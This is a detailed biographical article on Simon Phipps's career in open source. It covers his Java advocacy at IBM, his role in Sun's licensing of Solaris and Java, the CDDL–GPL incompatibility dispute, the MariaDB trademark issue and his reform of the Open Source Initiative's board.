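# Simon Phipps: a career in open source, from Sun Microsystems to European standards

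## Early career: networking, IBM and the move to Sun, 1982 to 2005

Simon Phipps, who goes by "webmink" online, is a British engineer who has spent most of his career promoting shared standards and open source software. He advocated for the Java programming language at IBM, ran the open source programme at Sun Microsystems and was twice president of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit. He has been its Standards and EU Policy Director since early 2020, according to the OSI's *Our team*.

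### Licences and standards

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. Computers usually run a translated version, and someone who has only that version can use the program but can hardly see how it works or repair it. Even someone with the source code generally needs the copyright owner's permission to copy or change it. A licence gives that permission, with any conditions the owner sets. An open source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the software for any purpose, without asking first.

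Some of these licences require little more than keeping the author's copyright notice on the code. Others include copyleft, a condition that anyone who passes on a changed version must do so under the same licence. Without this condition, a company can put the code into a closed product and deny its users the rights that the company itself received. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which Linux uses.

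The OSI, founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, ten criteria that a licence must meet to be approved, and a list of the licences it has approved. One criterion rules out licences that discriminate against a person or group. Another rules out licences that bar a field of use, such as those that allow only non-commercial use.

A technical standard is a published description of how products must behave so that those from different makers work together. For example, a standard can specify the messages that two computers exchange to deliver an e-mail. A licence applies to a particular body of code, so different companies can write their own programs to the same standard and license them differently. An open source licence for Java would have let anyone copy and alter Sun's code. A formal standard would not have affected Sun's rights over its code, but it would have let a committee,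 rather than Sun, decide what Java was.

### Networks and conferencing

Phipps took a degree in electronic engineering and started his first job in 1982, according to his *About The Author*. Almost all that is known about his next ten years comes from similar short biographies, which he wrote or supplied. According to these, he worked as a field engineer, programmer and systems analyst, and ran a software publishing company, but they give no dates.

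*Simon Phipps*, his biography on the podcast network TWiT, adds that he set up X.25 and e-mail networks for Unisys, an American computer maker. Unisys was formed in 1986, so he probably did this work in the late 1980s. X.25 was a standard for sending data in packets across telephone companies' networks, and businesses used it to link offices before the internet was open to them. He also worked with Open Systems Interconnection, a family of networking standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) meant to let any maker's computers exchange data. The internet displaced both. *UK role in Packet Switching (1)* describes the shift from X.25-era services, with restricted access through a single accountable provider, to an open network with many owners. Phipps's early work was therefore on standards that committees had agreed but the market largely passed over, which may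 be why he later talked so much about standards that developers adopt for themselves.

He joined IBM in 1991. His biographies credit him with work on "the first commercial collaborative conferencing software" but don't name the product, and the claim that it was the first is his own. It may have been Person to Person, which developers at IBM's Hursley laboratory, near Winchester, were working on at the time, though this is inferred only from the date and employer. IBM (1993) described Person to Person as a system for real-time conferencing and shared work between desktop computers, first announced for IBM's OS/2 operating system in November 1992.

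### Why IBM backed Sun's language

Sun released Java in 1995. A programmer compiles a Java program into an intermediate form called bytecode, and a second program, the Java virtual machine, runs the bytecode. The same Java program can run on different makes of computer without changes, but each operating system needs its own virtual machine, and IBM had many operating systems.

Java's ability to run on different systems also attracted IBM. Sager (1996), in the *Business Week* report *IBM AND SUN*, traced IBM's interest to researchers in mid-1995. One of them found that Java let him write a single version of an IBM computer language instead of one for each system. The researchers then saw a way to make IBM's incompatible computer lines work together over networks. Sun's president briefed IBM's chief executive by September, and in December IBM (1995) announced that it had licensed Java and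 would bring it to OS/2, AIX (its version of Unix) and Microsoft's Windows 3.1.

IBM also had a commercial reason to support Java, which Laura Werner, an IBM engineering manager, explained a few years later in *Getting Java ready for the world* (Werner, 1999). IBM made its money from servers, and a mainframe database is not much use without desktop programs that can use its data. Java was a cheap way to write those programs once for every desktop, and more programs meant more servers sold. Java might also loosen Microsoft's hold on the desktop. A Merrill Lynch analyst told Sager that IBM saw Java as "a potent wedge into Microsoft's Windows architecture".

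IBM did much of the porting at its Java Technology Centre at Hursley. In the second half of 1995 a team under Mike Cowlishaw, an IBM Fellow (the company's highest technical rank), spent several months evaluating Java and ported an early version to OS/2 and AIX. *IBM Java Activities* (Brackenbury, 1996), a message from a senior Hursley scientist to a Java mailing list, reported test releases for both systems on 26 January 1996, with work under way on two of IBM's larger systems and on Windows 3.1. The centre also ran seminars and mailing lists and handed out development kits, according to an article from inside the laboratory (Mounce, *Java*).

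### Phipps as IBM's evangelist

Phipps was an "evangelist", someone a software company pays to win developers and customers over to a technology, and he had to start with his colleagues. RedMonk's *Suns open source efforts gets a boost simon says* (2006) describes him at IBM "wandering around in a black polo neck", trying to get IBM staff, and then outsiders, to see why Java mattered. Sun was a RedMonk client by the time the piece was published.

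The fullest account of his pitch is a May 1998 report from the newsletter *Computergram*, which Tech Monitor keeps online. Phipps argued that companies did not have to choose between Microsoft and Java. Staff who needed word processing and spreadsheets could keep their Windows PCs, and all other company software could be delivered as Java programs through a web browser, on any machine. He compared Java to a tsunami, which passes unnoticed under small boats at sea and breaks only near the shore.

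Looking back at the 1997 JavaOne conference in *In A World Without Walls…*, Phipps (2010) wrote that Java was huge because it promised to break Microsoft's growing "stranglehold" on the industry. The same post describes a prank that year. Bill Gates was to speak at a neighbouring conference, and someone left pallets of T-shirts reading "In A World Without Fences, Who Needs Gates" on the pavement. Thousands of people put them on and went in to hear him. People suspected Sun, but according to Phipps the culprit worked in IBM's Java marketing team. Several readers of his blog remembered the shirts, but the attribution to IBM rests on his word.

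By 1999 Phipps was IBM's Chief Java and XML Evangelist and oversaw its worldwide marketing of XML. XML is a set of rules for labelling data with plain-text tags, so that programs from different makers can read the same file. He warned audiences of "entropy death", the point at which a computer system costs more than it is worth, and proposed avoiding it by adding agreed standards on top of existing systems instead of replacing them. IBM also donated its XML parsers, programs that read and check XML files, to a new open source project at Apache, and Sun donated one of its own.

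### Founder, co-founder or helper

Accounts of Phipps's part vary with the date and the audience. A biography for a 1999 conference, which the organiser Trifork still hosts, says he was "part of the team that recommended Java to IBM in 1995". ApacheCon's *Simon Phipps* (2008) says he "helped introduce" Java and XML at IBM, and TWiT says he "helped establish the Java Technology Centre". FOSDEM's *Simon Phipps*, written for a European open source conference, calls him "a co-founder of the Java business at IBM", and *board membership*, a consultancy profile by Phipps, calls him a "former IBM Java founder". The larger claims are not all recent. O'Reilly (2000), the technical publisher, said in a press release announcing him as a keynote speaker that he led "IBM's foray into Java".

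Documents from the time support the more modest accounts of Phipps's role. Brackenbury named Cowlishaw as leader of the 1995 evaluation, and Cowlishaw, in *Hursley projects*, lists the port of Java to OS/2 and the Java Technology Centre among his own main projects. Neither mentions Phipps. Some accounts credit Phipps with founding the centre and cite the *Computergram* report, but the reporter called him only "one of IBM's dedicated Java team". The report is also unreliable on dates, placing IBM's first Java licences in 1994, a year before IBM announced one. The evidence supports saying that Phipps "helped establish" the centre, but little more. He may well have been present when the team made its recommendation, and he certainly spoke for the centre in public afterwards.

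Later accounts also raise his rank at IBM. The Open Source Initiative credits him with a "C-level" role there, the level of a chief executive or chief financial officer. The press of the day called him an "evangelist" and, by early 2000, "chief e-business visionary". Despite the word "chief" in the second title, both were jobs in advocacy and marketing.

### Changing sides

An obvious weakness of IBM's bet was that Sun owned Java. IBM engineers had written much of Java's support for the world's languages and given it to Sun. By 1999, however, IBM had started putting some features into its own version first because, Werner explained, they were lower priorities for Sun and IBM could not wait. That December, Sun dropped its effort to make Java a formal international standard.

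Phipps led the public attack on Sun's control of Java. In remarks reported in Linux Today's *IBM Stirs Up Java Issue With Sun*, he said that Sun valued the Java brand above the industry's technology and was "burning trust". He said it had to "admit that it's proprietary or make it a standard". If Sun would not give up control, he expected the industry to move to a replacement built on open standards. That spring he also played down the importance of operating systems. In Linux Today's *An Interview with Simon Phipps, IBM's XML and Java Evangelist*, he predicted that people would look back and wonder what the fuss over Solaris and Windows had been about, and that within five years most would not know which system they were running.

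Within months, Phipps was working for Sun, the maker of Solaris. Phipps (2010) writes in *Last Day At Sun* that he joined at the JavaOne conference in mid-2000. That June, Webster (2000), in *Java*, linked to a report of a "war of nerves" between Sun and IBM over Java.

As Sun's chief technology evangelist, Phipps continued to promote standards but shifted his focus. In 2001 he told a conference that "shared standards make the world of the Internet possible" (*Sun evangelist preaches software as services model*, 2001). On a panel at Harvard Business School in February 2002, he asked why a new industry group for web services standards had invited Sun so late (Taft, *Sun Evangelist Questions Standards Process*, 2002).

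In 2000 Phipps had said that Java was proprietary, but by 2004 he had reversed his position. InternetNews' *IBM Prods Sun to Open Up Java* reports that he told a developer conference that year that he believed Java was already open source, and asked why IBM did not offer an open source version of its own. An IBM vice president replied by offering to work with Sun on one. Phipps was wrong by the OSI's definition, because Java was still proprietary and Sun had yet to release its code under an approved licence.

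### The Open Mobile Alliance

Phipps also lists himself as a founding director of the Open Mobile Alliance, a body that writes standards for mobile phone services. Nearly 200 companies announced it on 12 June 2002. According to LinuxDevices' *Open Mobile Alliance aims to spur mobile devices* (2002), it combined the WAP Forum, which had set the rules for early web pages on phones, with a newer initiative on mobile architecture, and four smaller groups said they would join. Pinsent Masons' *Tech giants launch open mobile alliance* lists Sun among the members, alongside Microsoft, Nokia, Vodafone and IBM. By late August the Open Mobile Alliance (2002) had released its first five specifications for comment, which covered downloading content to any maker's phone and attaching usage rights to it.

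Companies House, the UK company register, lists a Simon Phipps among the officers in its *Company Overview for OPEN MOBILE ALLIANCE LTD*, which supports his claim to a formal role. He was one of many directors, though. Jari Alvinen of Nokia led the organisation from its inception until 2008, according to the Open Mobile Alliance (2008), and its member companies developed the specifications.

### blogs.sun.com

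The staff blogging site is better documented because Tim Bray, who helped build it, wrote an account of what happened. Bray, a co-author of the XML specification, was new to Sun in the spring of 2004 and thought his own blog was one of the reasons the company had hired him. Bray (2004) wrote that Phipps had been "evangelizing the virtues of blogging" inside Sun, to the point where Jonathan Schwartz, soon to be its president, was talking about it in public.

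Others then did the work. Patrick Chanezon circulated an internal manifesto, and Bray called a meeting for 7 April, which Schwartz unexpectedly attended. Many of the twenty or thirty people there knew colleagues who wanted to speak publicly about their work but feared being fired for it. An old company rule did make it a firing offence to do so without approval from management and the lawyers. Schwartz asked Bray to draft a replacement. John Fowler, another Sun executive, improved the draft, two lawyers reviewed it, and Sun posted it internally before the end of the month.

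The policy, which Bray (2004) published on 2 May, encouraged Sun employees to tell the world about their work "without asking permission first". It barred them from giving away trade secrets or discussing revenue, the share price or the shipping dates of future products. Most of the rest was advice, such as to write about what they knew. It warned that a Solaris architect who ranted about whether Sun should open-source Java risked being embarrassed by a real expert.

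Phipps argued in support of the site that a company that wants to sound authentic should let the employees it trusts speak directly to its customers, a view that Common Craft's *Sun is Blog Heaven* took from a magazine article. Four years later, Bray (2008) wrote in *Blogging News* that the experiment was "almost all upside", though he was not neutral. By the time Phipps left Sun in 2010, he put the number of staff bloggers at around 1,200.

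His 2008 conference biography calls him the site's co-founder. By Bray's account, Phipps prepared the ground by advocating for the idea, and Chanezon, Bray and Schwartz turned it into a policy. Datamation reported that when Sun hired Dave Johnson, who wrote the blogging software it had chosen that June, Johnson named five colleagues he was honoured to be working with. Phipps was not among them. In his farewell post, Phipps claimed less credit than his biographies gave him, writing of Sun's achievements, including the blogs, that "plenty of it wasn't my idea".

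By the mid-2000s, his role at Sun had widened to what Trifork's *Simon Phipps, Sun Microsystems* calls "articulating their open source strategy". Sun made him its chief open source officer in 2005.

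## Releasing Sun's software as open source, 2005 to 2010

By the summer of 2005, many separate groups at Sun were releasing open source software, and the company wanted one person to coordinate them. Bray (2005) gave this reason when he announced Phipps's appointment on 18 August and called him "the obvious choice". Phipps said he had already been doing the work for about two years (IT World Canada, *Sun creates open source office*). His new office reported to Hal Stern, the chief technology officer for software (Linux Today, *Sun Sets Up Open-Source Office*).

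Sun had tried something similar before. Danese Cooper, who had since moved to Intel, started an Open Source Programs Office at Sun in 2000 and ran it for three years. By her account, its main job was to keep the websites of Sun's open source projects running.

### The job

To release an old commercial product as open source, Sun had to clear the rights to its code, choose a licence, give outside developers a say in the product's future and keep to the terms of any code it had taken from others. Separate product groups did most of this work. Phipps told eWeek (*Sun Cashes in on OpenSolaris*, 2006) that he was the "catalyst" who linked the groups, found them advice and advised Sun's executives on licensing and governance. He also had to devise business models that would "keep the developers paid". Solaris customers got the software free and paid for support, updates and indemnity (Sun's promise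 to protect them if someone sued over the code).

Phipps had little power to give orders. When he took the post, he said he couldn't tell the OpenOffice developers what to do. He compared coordinating so many projects to "herding squirrels". As late as June 2006, RedMonk called his role "titular" and had heard that he was only then getting some budget.

Phipps found complying with other people's licence terms the easy part, because Sun already had a process for checking the commercial licences of bought-in code. In Intel's *Simon Phipps Talks the Past, Present, and Future of Open Source*, he recalled that Sun only had to work out how open source licences resembled commercial ones, then describe them with parameters it could track from the code's arrival to the product's release. For a GPL component, for example, the parameters would need to show that Sun owed its customers the source code.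 He also said he suspected that anyone who found compliance onerous was trying to evade a licence.

In April 2005 Sun announced a five-member advisory board for OpenSolaris, the open source version of Solaris. Outside developers in a pilot programme elected two members, and Sun appointed Phipps, another employee and one person from the wider free software community. In February 2006 Sun approved a charter that made the board an independent governing body.

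### Clearing the rights to Solaris

Solaris was Sun's version of Unix, the operating system that AT&T had developed and licensed to computer makers. Its code was some twenty years old and had many owners. In *Interview with Simon Phipps*, Phipps told the journalist Glyn Moody how Sun cleared the code for release, starting in 2000 or 2001. Engineers in the Solaris group traced the code's origins, which he called "licensing archaeology", by comparing files with code of known origin and looking at how programmers had named variables, indented lines and worded comments. Lawyers could then check old licences, and Sun asked other owners for permission to publish. Most agreed, but some companies no longer existed. Makers of video cards, who had explained their chips to Sun under trade secret terms, refused to let it publish the code it had written using that information.

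Sun's own Unix licence was another obstacle, though Phipps did not mention it to Moody. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2008), Sun's 1994 agreement with Novell, then the owner of Unix, required Sun to keep the licensed code confidential for 20 years. In February 2003 Sun paid $9,143,451 to the SCO Group, which had taken over the Unix licensing business, for a new agreement that lifted the secrecy terms and gave Sun hardware drivers it wanted for Solaris on Intel machines. The court found that Sun could not have published OpenSolaris under the old secrecy terms. It also found that SCO had needed Novell's approval to change them, and in its final judgment, *SCO Grp v. Novell Inc* (2008), it awarded Novell $2,547,817 of the money.

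In 2003 SCO sued IBM for $1 billion, alleging that IBM had put Unix code into Linux, but it never produced evidence, according to IT Pro's *SCO hit with Novell court ruling*. Phipps told Intel that he later found Sun's OEM division, which sold to other manufacturers, about to announce a big deal with a mobile company that turned out to be what he called "the fundraising wing of SCO". The people negotiating it saw it as a deal about Java and Solaris that had no bearing on open source. Phipps says he stopped the deal, and that it would have ruined Sun's name among the developers Sun was trying to win back. He concluded that a company has one reputation, which its open source office can't protect by looking only at open source projects.

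He is the only source for this story, and he gives no date for it. Sun's reputation was also not as good as the story suggests, because SCO had described the 2003 agreement as part of SCOsource, its campaign to collect licence fees from Linux users.

### Choosing a licence for Solaris

Phipps told Moody that people inside Sun favoured three kinds of licence. Some wanted the BSD licence, which has no copyleft, because Solaris descended partly from the Unix that the University of California, Berkeley, had released under it. Many of the younger engineers wanted the GPL. Others preferred the Mozilla Public License, which was first used for the Netscape web browser's code and applies copyleft file by file.

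By Phipps's account, Sun chose a file-by-file licence over the GPL because parts of Solaris were closed. The GPL covers a program as a whole, so if Sun had put its own files under it while other companies' files in the same system stayed closed, outsiders could not lawfully have distributed a working copy. Under a file-by-file licence, anyone who changes an open file must publish that file but can ship it alongside closed ones.

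Sun adapted the Mozilla licence into the Common Development and Distribution License (CDDL). Other companies had already made their own versions of the Mozilla licence, and lawyers had to study each one. Sun therefore wrote the CDDL so that anyone could reuse it unchanged. Phipps called it "the last clone of the Mozilla license that would ever need to be made". In eWeek's *Sun CTO New License Protects Developer Rights*, Sun's chief technology officer defended the CDDL by saying that it explicitly freed developers from fear of Sun's patents as well as its copyrights.

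The OSI approved the CDDL in January 2005. Sun released DTrace, a tool for diagnosing faults in a running system, on 25 January and most of the remaining Solaris code on 14 June.

Sun chose the licence for Solaris seven months before it made Phipps Chief Open Source Officer, and published most of the code two months before, although the biography on his website says he "oversaw" the release in that role. He was informally involved earlier. In December 2004, as chief technology evangelist, he told Galli that there were still "multiple opinions inside Sun" on the licence (*Sun License Thumbs Nose at GPL*, 2004). Jonathan Schwartz, Sun's president, set the policy of opening its software, and a team that included Claire Giordano and the Solaris engineer Andrew Tucker worked on the licence, the CDDL. Phipps once introduced Cooper as the person who "actually wrote" it.

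### Why CDDL and GPL code are hard to combine

A programmer can add a DTrace file, licensed under the CDDL, to the GPL-licensed Linux kernel on her own machine. If she gives the result to someone else, the GPL requires her to license the whole program under the GPL and add no further restrictions. But the CDDL requires her to keep the DTrace file under the CDDL, which has conditions that the GPL lacks. *Re* (2007), a message to a Debian mailing list, quotes the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, on two of them. The CDDL requires people to keep all attribution notices, while the GPL protects only certain kinds, and the CDDL withdraws the licence from users who make certain aggressive uses of patents. The programmer therefore can't satisfy both licences, although both are open source. Only the copyright owners can solve the problem, by offering their code on other terms.

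The DTrace file is easier to combine with closed code, because the GPL's requirements don't apply. Darren Moffat, an OpenSolaris developer, wrote that this was one of the main reasons for the CDDL's design. He was thinking of companies that wanted to build OpenSolaris into appliances with their own closed software.

The conflict soon affected individual projects. Phipps liked to cite Nexenta, which combined the Solaris kernel with the familiar tools of a Linux system, as a sign that the Linux and Solaris worlds were merging. LWN's *Debian and Nexenta collide* treated the same project as an example of the licence clash that Sun's choice had made almost inevitable. Then the developer of cdrtools, a widely used set of programs for writing CDs, moved parts of it to the CDDL and denied that this conflicted with the GPL. Debian's maintainers disagreed and started their own version from the last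 GPL code, as they explained in *Forking cdrtools as cdrkit*.

Lawyers never settled whether Solaris code could legally be distributed with Linux. In 2016 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, did its own legal review and then began shipping ZFS, a file system from Solaris, as a separate module for the Linux kernel. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that holds some Linux copyrights, argued that this infringed those copyrights.

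### Did Sun intend the conflict?

Sun knew about the incompatibility when it submitted the CDDL to the OSI. Giordano wrote in the submission letter that the license was "not expected to be compatible with the GPL". Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, told Galli that Sun wanted "a moat against the barbarians at the gate".

Cooper, an insider, supported this suspicion in May 2006, when she joined a session that Phipps was giving at Debian's annual conference in Mexico. She said, "Mozilla was selected partially because it is GPL incompatible," and that the engineers who had written Solaris had demanded this. According to *truth and truthiness* (2006), a post on a KDE developers' blog, she said that they had threatened to quit.

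Phipps told the same audience that he disagreed with her "to some degree". He said that the engineers had wanted something like the BSD licence, while Sun wanted copyleft, and that waiting for the next version of the GPL would have delayed the release for years. *Re* (2006), another Debian mailing list message, pointed out that this explained why Sun had rejected the GPL but not whether it had made the CDDL incompatible on purpose. In September Phipps answered more directly, and angrily, on an OpenSolaris mailing list. He wrote that Cooper had misrepresented the engineers because she "lost an argument inside Sun", where she had supported the GPL, and called her statement "spiteful".

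Phipps's explanation accounts for rejecting the GPL but not for choosing the CDDL, since the BSD licence would also have allowed closed parts and, in its modern form, is compatible with the GPL. Sun also wanted copyleft and patent terms, which explains the choice without any hostility to Linux. Bryan Cantrill, one of DTrace's creators, recalled in 2015 that he and a Sun lawyer had expected to see it in Linux within a month or two years. In an interview that OSNews quoted after she left Sun, Cooper spoke of a "virtuous cycle" in which Solaris and Linux would improve each other. Some engineers probably did welcome the incompatibility, as she said, but the evidence doesn't show that it was Sun's main purpose, and she herself said it was "partially" the reason.

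### SPARC and Java

In March 2006 Sun published the design of its UltraSPARC T1 processor under the GPL. Engineers write such designs in a hardware description language, so Sun could license the files much as it would license software. Phipps's biography says he oversaw the opening of "the SPARC architecture", which is too broad because the architecture, the set of instructions that a SPARC chip executes, was already a published standard. Sun's release added a working design for one chip that executes those instructions.

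Sun left Java until last because it had long feared that a rival would take over the language with an incompatible version. Phipps told Moody that this fear began to fade around 2003, when a large community of developers was building open source tools on Java and no single company seemed likely to take control of it. The collapse in Sun's share price after the dot-com boom had also forced the company to rethink its approach to software.

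Many people expected Sun to use the CDDL again. Linux Today's *Digging Deep into the Sun GPL Announcement* pointed out that this would have made Java open source but kept its code out of Linux and existing open source Java projects such as Kaffe. According to Phipps, Sun asked who was not yet using Java and found that it was Linux users. Distributions such as Debian and Fedora would not carry Java under its existing licence, and Sun's own package did not install properly on Debian. Releasing Java under the licence that Linux used would end a long quarrel and enlarge the market.

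He also argued that the GPL would stop a monopolist from developing its own version of Java in secret. This was only partly true, because copyleft takes effect only when a company distributes its version. A rival could still have developed a version in secret, but Sun could have used the code once the rival distributed it.

The choice was awkward for Schwartz, who had attacked the GPL in 2005 for requiring poorer countries to give their software back to the richest one. Bray publicly disagreed with him in *License Craziness* (2005). When Moody asked Phipps why Schwartz had changed his mind, Phipps replied, "I'm not sure he was wrong."

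Sun announced the open source release of Java on 13 November 2006. The company began with the Java virtual machine, the compiler and the software for simpler phones, and promised the rest over the following months, according to ADTmag's *Sun Releases Java Platforms under GPLv2* (2006). Bray (2006), in *Java Is Free*, expected "pain" in clearing the libraries for release. These are the ready-made code that Java programs use for common tasks. Sun released most of them in May 2007 but had to leave out some parts it didn't own. The project took the name OpenJDK.

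Sun added the Classpath exception to the GPL for Java's libraries. Under the plain GPL, a company selling a payroll program written in Java would risk having to release the program under the GPL too, because it links to Java's GPL-licensed libraries to work out dates and print payslips. Few commercial developers could have used the open version safely on those terms. The exception lets the company link to the libraries and sell its own program on any terms, but if it fixes a fault in the date library and ships the altered library, it must publish that fix. Sun borrowed the exception from an existing open source Java project, according to an explanation reposted in *of Java & GPL2* (2006).

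At the launch, Schwartz and Rich Green, the head of software, appeared on stage in Santa Clara. Sun Microsystems' *Sun Open Sources Java Platform and Releases Source Code Under GPL License* (2006) lists Phipps for a question session in the virtual world Second Life, as an avatar alongside Bray and Mark Shuttleworth, the founder of Ubuntu. A writer at the Eclipse Foundation, which hosted a rival to Sun's programming tools, praised Phipps's perseverance over Java in *Congratulations Simon*. Phipps commented on a post by Eclipse's director, Milinkovich (2006), thanking him on behalf of the team, in which he said he had played "a small part". His description of his role fits the other evidence better than "oversaw" does.

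### Apache and the compatibility tests

Bray had also written that Sun planned no short-term changes to Java's compatibility tests. This mattered to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects. Since May 2005 its Harmony project had been writing an independent version of Java under Apache's licence, which has no copyleft. By April 2007 Harmony covered more than 95 per cent of Java 5's programming interface and could run common programs, according to InfoQ's *Apache Harmony Questions Sun Regarding JCK License Terms* (2007). The specification's licence required Harmony to prove its compatibility by passing a test kit that only Sun could supply.

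Apache had been asking for the test kit since August 2006. Sun's terms included a "field of use" restriction, which would have limited what people could use the tested software for. On 10 April 2007 Geir Magnusson, who led Harmony, gave Sun 30 days to offer acceptable terms or explain publicly why it could not, in *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* (Magnusson, 2007). He argued that Sun was protecting its commercial Java business and breaking a contract. The rules of the Java Community Process, the body that agreed Java's specifications, barred the company leading a specification from restricting independent versions. Magnusson added that no open source licence could include a field of use restriction, so Apache could not have distributed the tested code under its own licence.

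Phipps replied ten days later in a blog comment, which *A Response from Sun* (2007) reprinted. He wrote that the matter was "very complex" and would not benefit from "one-sided open letters", and that any resolution would come from quiet discussions already under way. The Eclipse blogger accepted that Sun might not want to negotiate in public but asked whether it would treat other open source versions of Java as it treated its own. Sun's official answer, summarised in *Sun's Initial Response to the Open Letter by Apache* (2007), was that Java had many stakeholders and Sun could not please them all. Sun said it was working towards an open source Java under the GPL, and that this work included the tests.

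In August 2007 Sun offered the tests on easier terms, but only to GPL projects that took most of their code from OpenJDK, which excluded Harmony. Apache had the stronger case on principle because the Open Source Definition prohibits field-of-use limits. Phipps himself later complained to Intel of a "dreadful movement" to impose them, and he had publicly attacked Sun's control of Java when he worked for IBM. He may have had no authority as a Sun executive to concede the point, and what he argued in private is unknown.

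### Oracle

Oracle's $7.4 billion takeover of Sun received its last major regulatory approval in January 2010. Schwartz left in early February, and Phipps's last day was 8 March. The Register (2010) called his departure a resignation, but CRN's *Sun's Open-Source Exec Departs In Wake Of Oracle Acquisition* noted that he had not said whether he left by choice. Internet News' *Does Oracle Losing Sun's Open Source Chief Matter?* (2010) praised his insight but doubted that losing him would tangibly affect Oracle.

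In his farewell post, Phipps wrote that Sun had released important software under licences that guaranteed its users' freedom "regardless of who owns the copyrights". A few months later, in August, a leaked internal memo showed that Oracle would stop producing OpenSolaris and publish source code only after each commercial release. The CDDL could not prevent this, because a copyright owner doesn't need a licence to use its own code and can keep new versions closed. But Oracle could not take back what Sun had already published. Earlier that month, former OpenSolaris developers had announced their own continuation, illumos. They had to write replacements for the parts that Sun had never been able to open.

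OpenJDK did better. In October 2010 IBM switched its effort from Harmony to Oracle's project. Oracle kept the restriction on the tests, although in 2007 it had proposed making the Java Community Process independent of any vendor. Apache resigned from the process's executive committee in December 2010 and closed Harmony in 2011. Oracle and most other suppliers now build their versions of Java from OpenJDK.

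## Consultant, columnist and twice president of the OSI, 2010 to 2020

On 10 May 2010, two months after Phipps left Sun, ForgeRock, a company started by former Sun executives, announced that he would join its board and executive team as chief strategy officer, according to eWeek's *Former Sun Execs Land at ForgeRock*. One of its products came from Sun's OpenSSO, which lets people sign in once and then use many applications. Oracle had declared OpenSSO "not strategic" and later withdrew one edition from download, ADTmag reported. ForgeRock continued the code under the name OpenAM and offered support and training for it. It didn't need Oracle's consent to do this, just as illumos didn't need it to continue OpenSolaris.

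Phipps stayed about a year. In 2012 he founded Meshed Insights, a consultancy. Its *Welcome!* (2013) describes its work as advising open source communities on governance and licensing, advising companies on strategy, and writing for publications. In March 2015 he joined Wipro, an Indian IT services company, as director of its open source advisory practice. That job was brief, and his 2017 conference biography lists him as managing director of Meshed Insights again. It also lists unpaid seats on the boards of the OSI, The Document Foundation (which looks after the LibreOffice office suite) and the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights charity.

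### The MariaDB Foundation

Monty Widenius, a founder of MySQL, developed the MariaDB database from MySQL's code. He and Phipps had both worked at Sun. Early in 2013 Widenius asked Phipps to help make the new MariaDB Foundation an independent steward of the project, and in April Phipps became the foundation's part-time interim chief executive. He wrote in *Taking MariaDB Foundation Forward* (Phipps, 2013) that he planned to serve at least until the members had elected a board.

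The database's name was a problem because an open source licence doesn't cover names. SkySQL, a venture-backed start-up, had acquired the trademark along with Widenius's company, Monty Program. Other suppliers could therefore work on the database as SkySQL's equals, but they could not use the name commercially as SkySQL could.

Phipps left in August 2014, and SkySQL renamed itself MariaDB that autumn. Stewart Smith, a former MySQL developer, guessed that the trademark was why he left (Smith, *MariaDB trademarks and advice for your project*, 2014), and a comment under the post, evidently from Phipps, confirmed it. According to the comment, he had joined to design governance for an independent community in which SkySQL would be one of several members. When he proposed "trademark neutrality", SkySQL preferred to exploit the name, and he concluded that the foundation could not be independent.

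Widenius replied in the same thread that control of the source code mattered more. The foundation owned the names "MariaDB Foundation" and "MariaDB server", so it decided where to keep the official code, and anyone could contribute. He added that the Linux Foundation doesn't own the Linux trademark either. In *Why SkySQL becoming MariaDB Corporation* (Widenius, 2014), he argued that a company with the project's name would put more developers on it.

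Monty Program's owners had already decided who could profit from the name before Phipps arrived. Henrik Ingo, a former employee, wrote under Smith's post that in 2010 seven of the company's fourteen employees had voted to give the trademark and websites to a nonprofit. Nobody voted against, but the board overruled them. Phipps and Ingo were asking who could profit from the name, but Widenius answered by explaining who could change the code.

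### A board that chose itself

Phipps had attended the OSI's board meetings as an observer since 2008. On 11 March 2010, three days after his last day at Sun, he announced that the board had elected him a director from 1 April.

Since the OSI's founding, its directors had chosen their own successors, and it had no members to elect them. OStatic's *Will Simon Phipps Energize OSI?* reported that Ken Coar, then a director, conceded this was not "a terribly representative model". In *Change at OSI* (Phipps, 2010), Phipps called it a "supreme court" model and said he wanted one based on members. He wanted the OSI to keep approving licences but also to work on education and policy. He credited Andrew Oliver and Danese Cooper, his old opponent in the CDDL dispute, with starting the change.

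Critics doubted that anything would come of it. One, quoted in Linux Today's *OSI Board Addition May Bring Needed Change*, respected the directors individually but thought the organisation fell short of its potential. Phipps largely agreed. In a June 2010 column that the OSI reposted as *Your Chance To Change OSI*, he wrote that many of the criticisms of the OSI were deserved. The directors were practically its only volunteers, and it had no members to elect replacements. In 2009 the board had invited 50 people to discuss the problem online, and they had worked through the options without creating a membership body. But the board had now set term limits, so seats would become vacant. He asked the critics to help write a new charter.

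The OSI was still using the old method in March 2011. Cooper and Russ Nelson had reached the term limit after ten years each, and the directors could not choose between three candidates for the two seats. Phipps reported in the OSI's *Board Meeting Report* that they created an eleventh seat and took all three. At the same meeting, the directors agreed to let open source communities become members and take part in governance. Phipps hoped to have simple rules for this by the middle of the year.

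It took until the following February. Webster (2012), in *Open Source Initiative affiliates announced at FOSDEM*, relayed a news report that said three years of attempted reform had stalled and some of the original plans had come to nothing. Phipps answered in the OSI's *OSI Announces New Initiatives* that a member-led body had proved "hard to invent", so the board had decided to change the OSI in steps.

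### Affiliates and individual members

The first step was to sign up other nonprofits as affiliates. Phipps recruited them, while fellow director Jim Jagielski drafted the agreement. The board's minutes for 1 February 2012 list eleven, including Apache, Mozilla, Eclipse and the Linux Foundation, with Phipps still pursuing four more. Three days later he announced twelve affiliates at FOSDEM in Brussels.

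In March the affiliates nominated candidates for the board for the first time. The directors still cast the votes, but they reserved two of the three vacancies for the affiliates' nominees, according to the minutes of the election. Those two seats went to Mike Milinkovich of Eclipse and Luis Villa, whom Mozilla had nominated. Deborah Bryant, who promoted open source in government, took the third.

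The board made Phipps president on 19 May 2012, in the only contested officer election that day. According to the minutes, he planned for affiliates to elect most directors and individual members to elect a few, while companies would elect none for at least two years. Anyone could become a voting individual member for $40, and these members would initially fill one seat. The next day, Milinkovich questioned a separate plan to let working groups choose directors. That day's minutes show that the board dropped the plan and decided to give individual members more seats instead.

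Individual membership opened in July. In 2013 individual members elected their first director, Richard Fontana. LWN's *OSI Welcomes Member-Elected Director* described the election as part of a move from an appointed board to an elected one.

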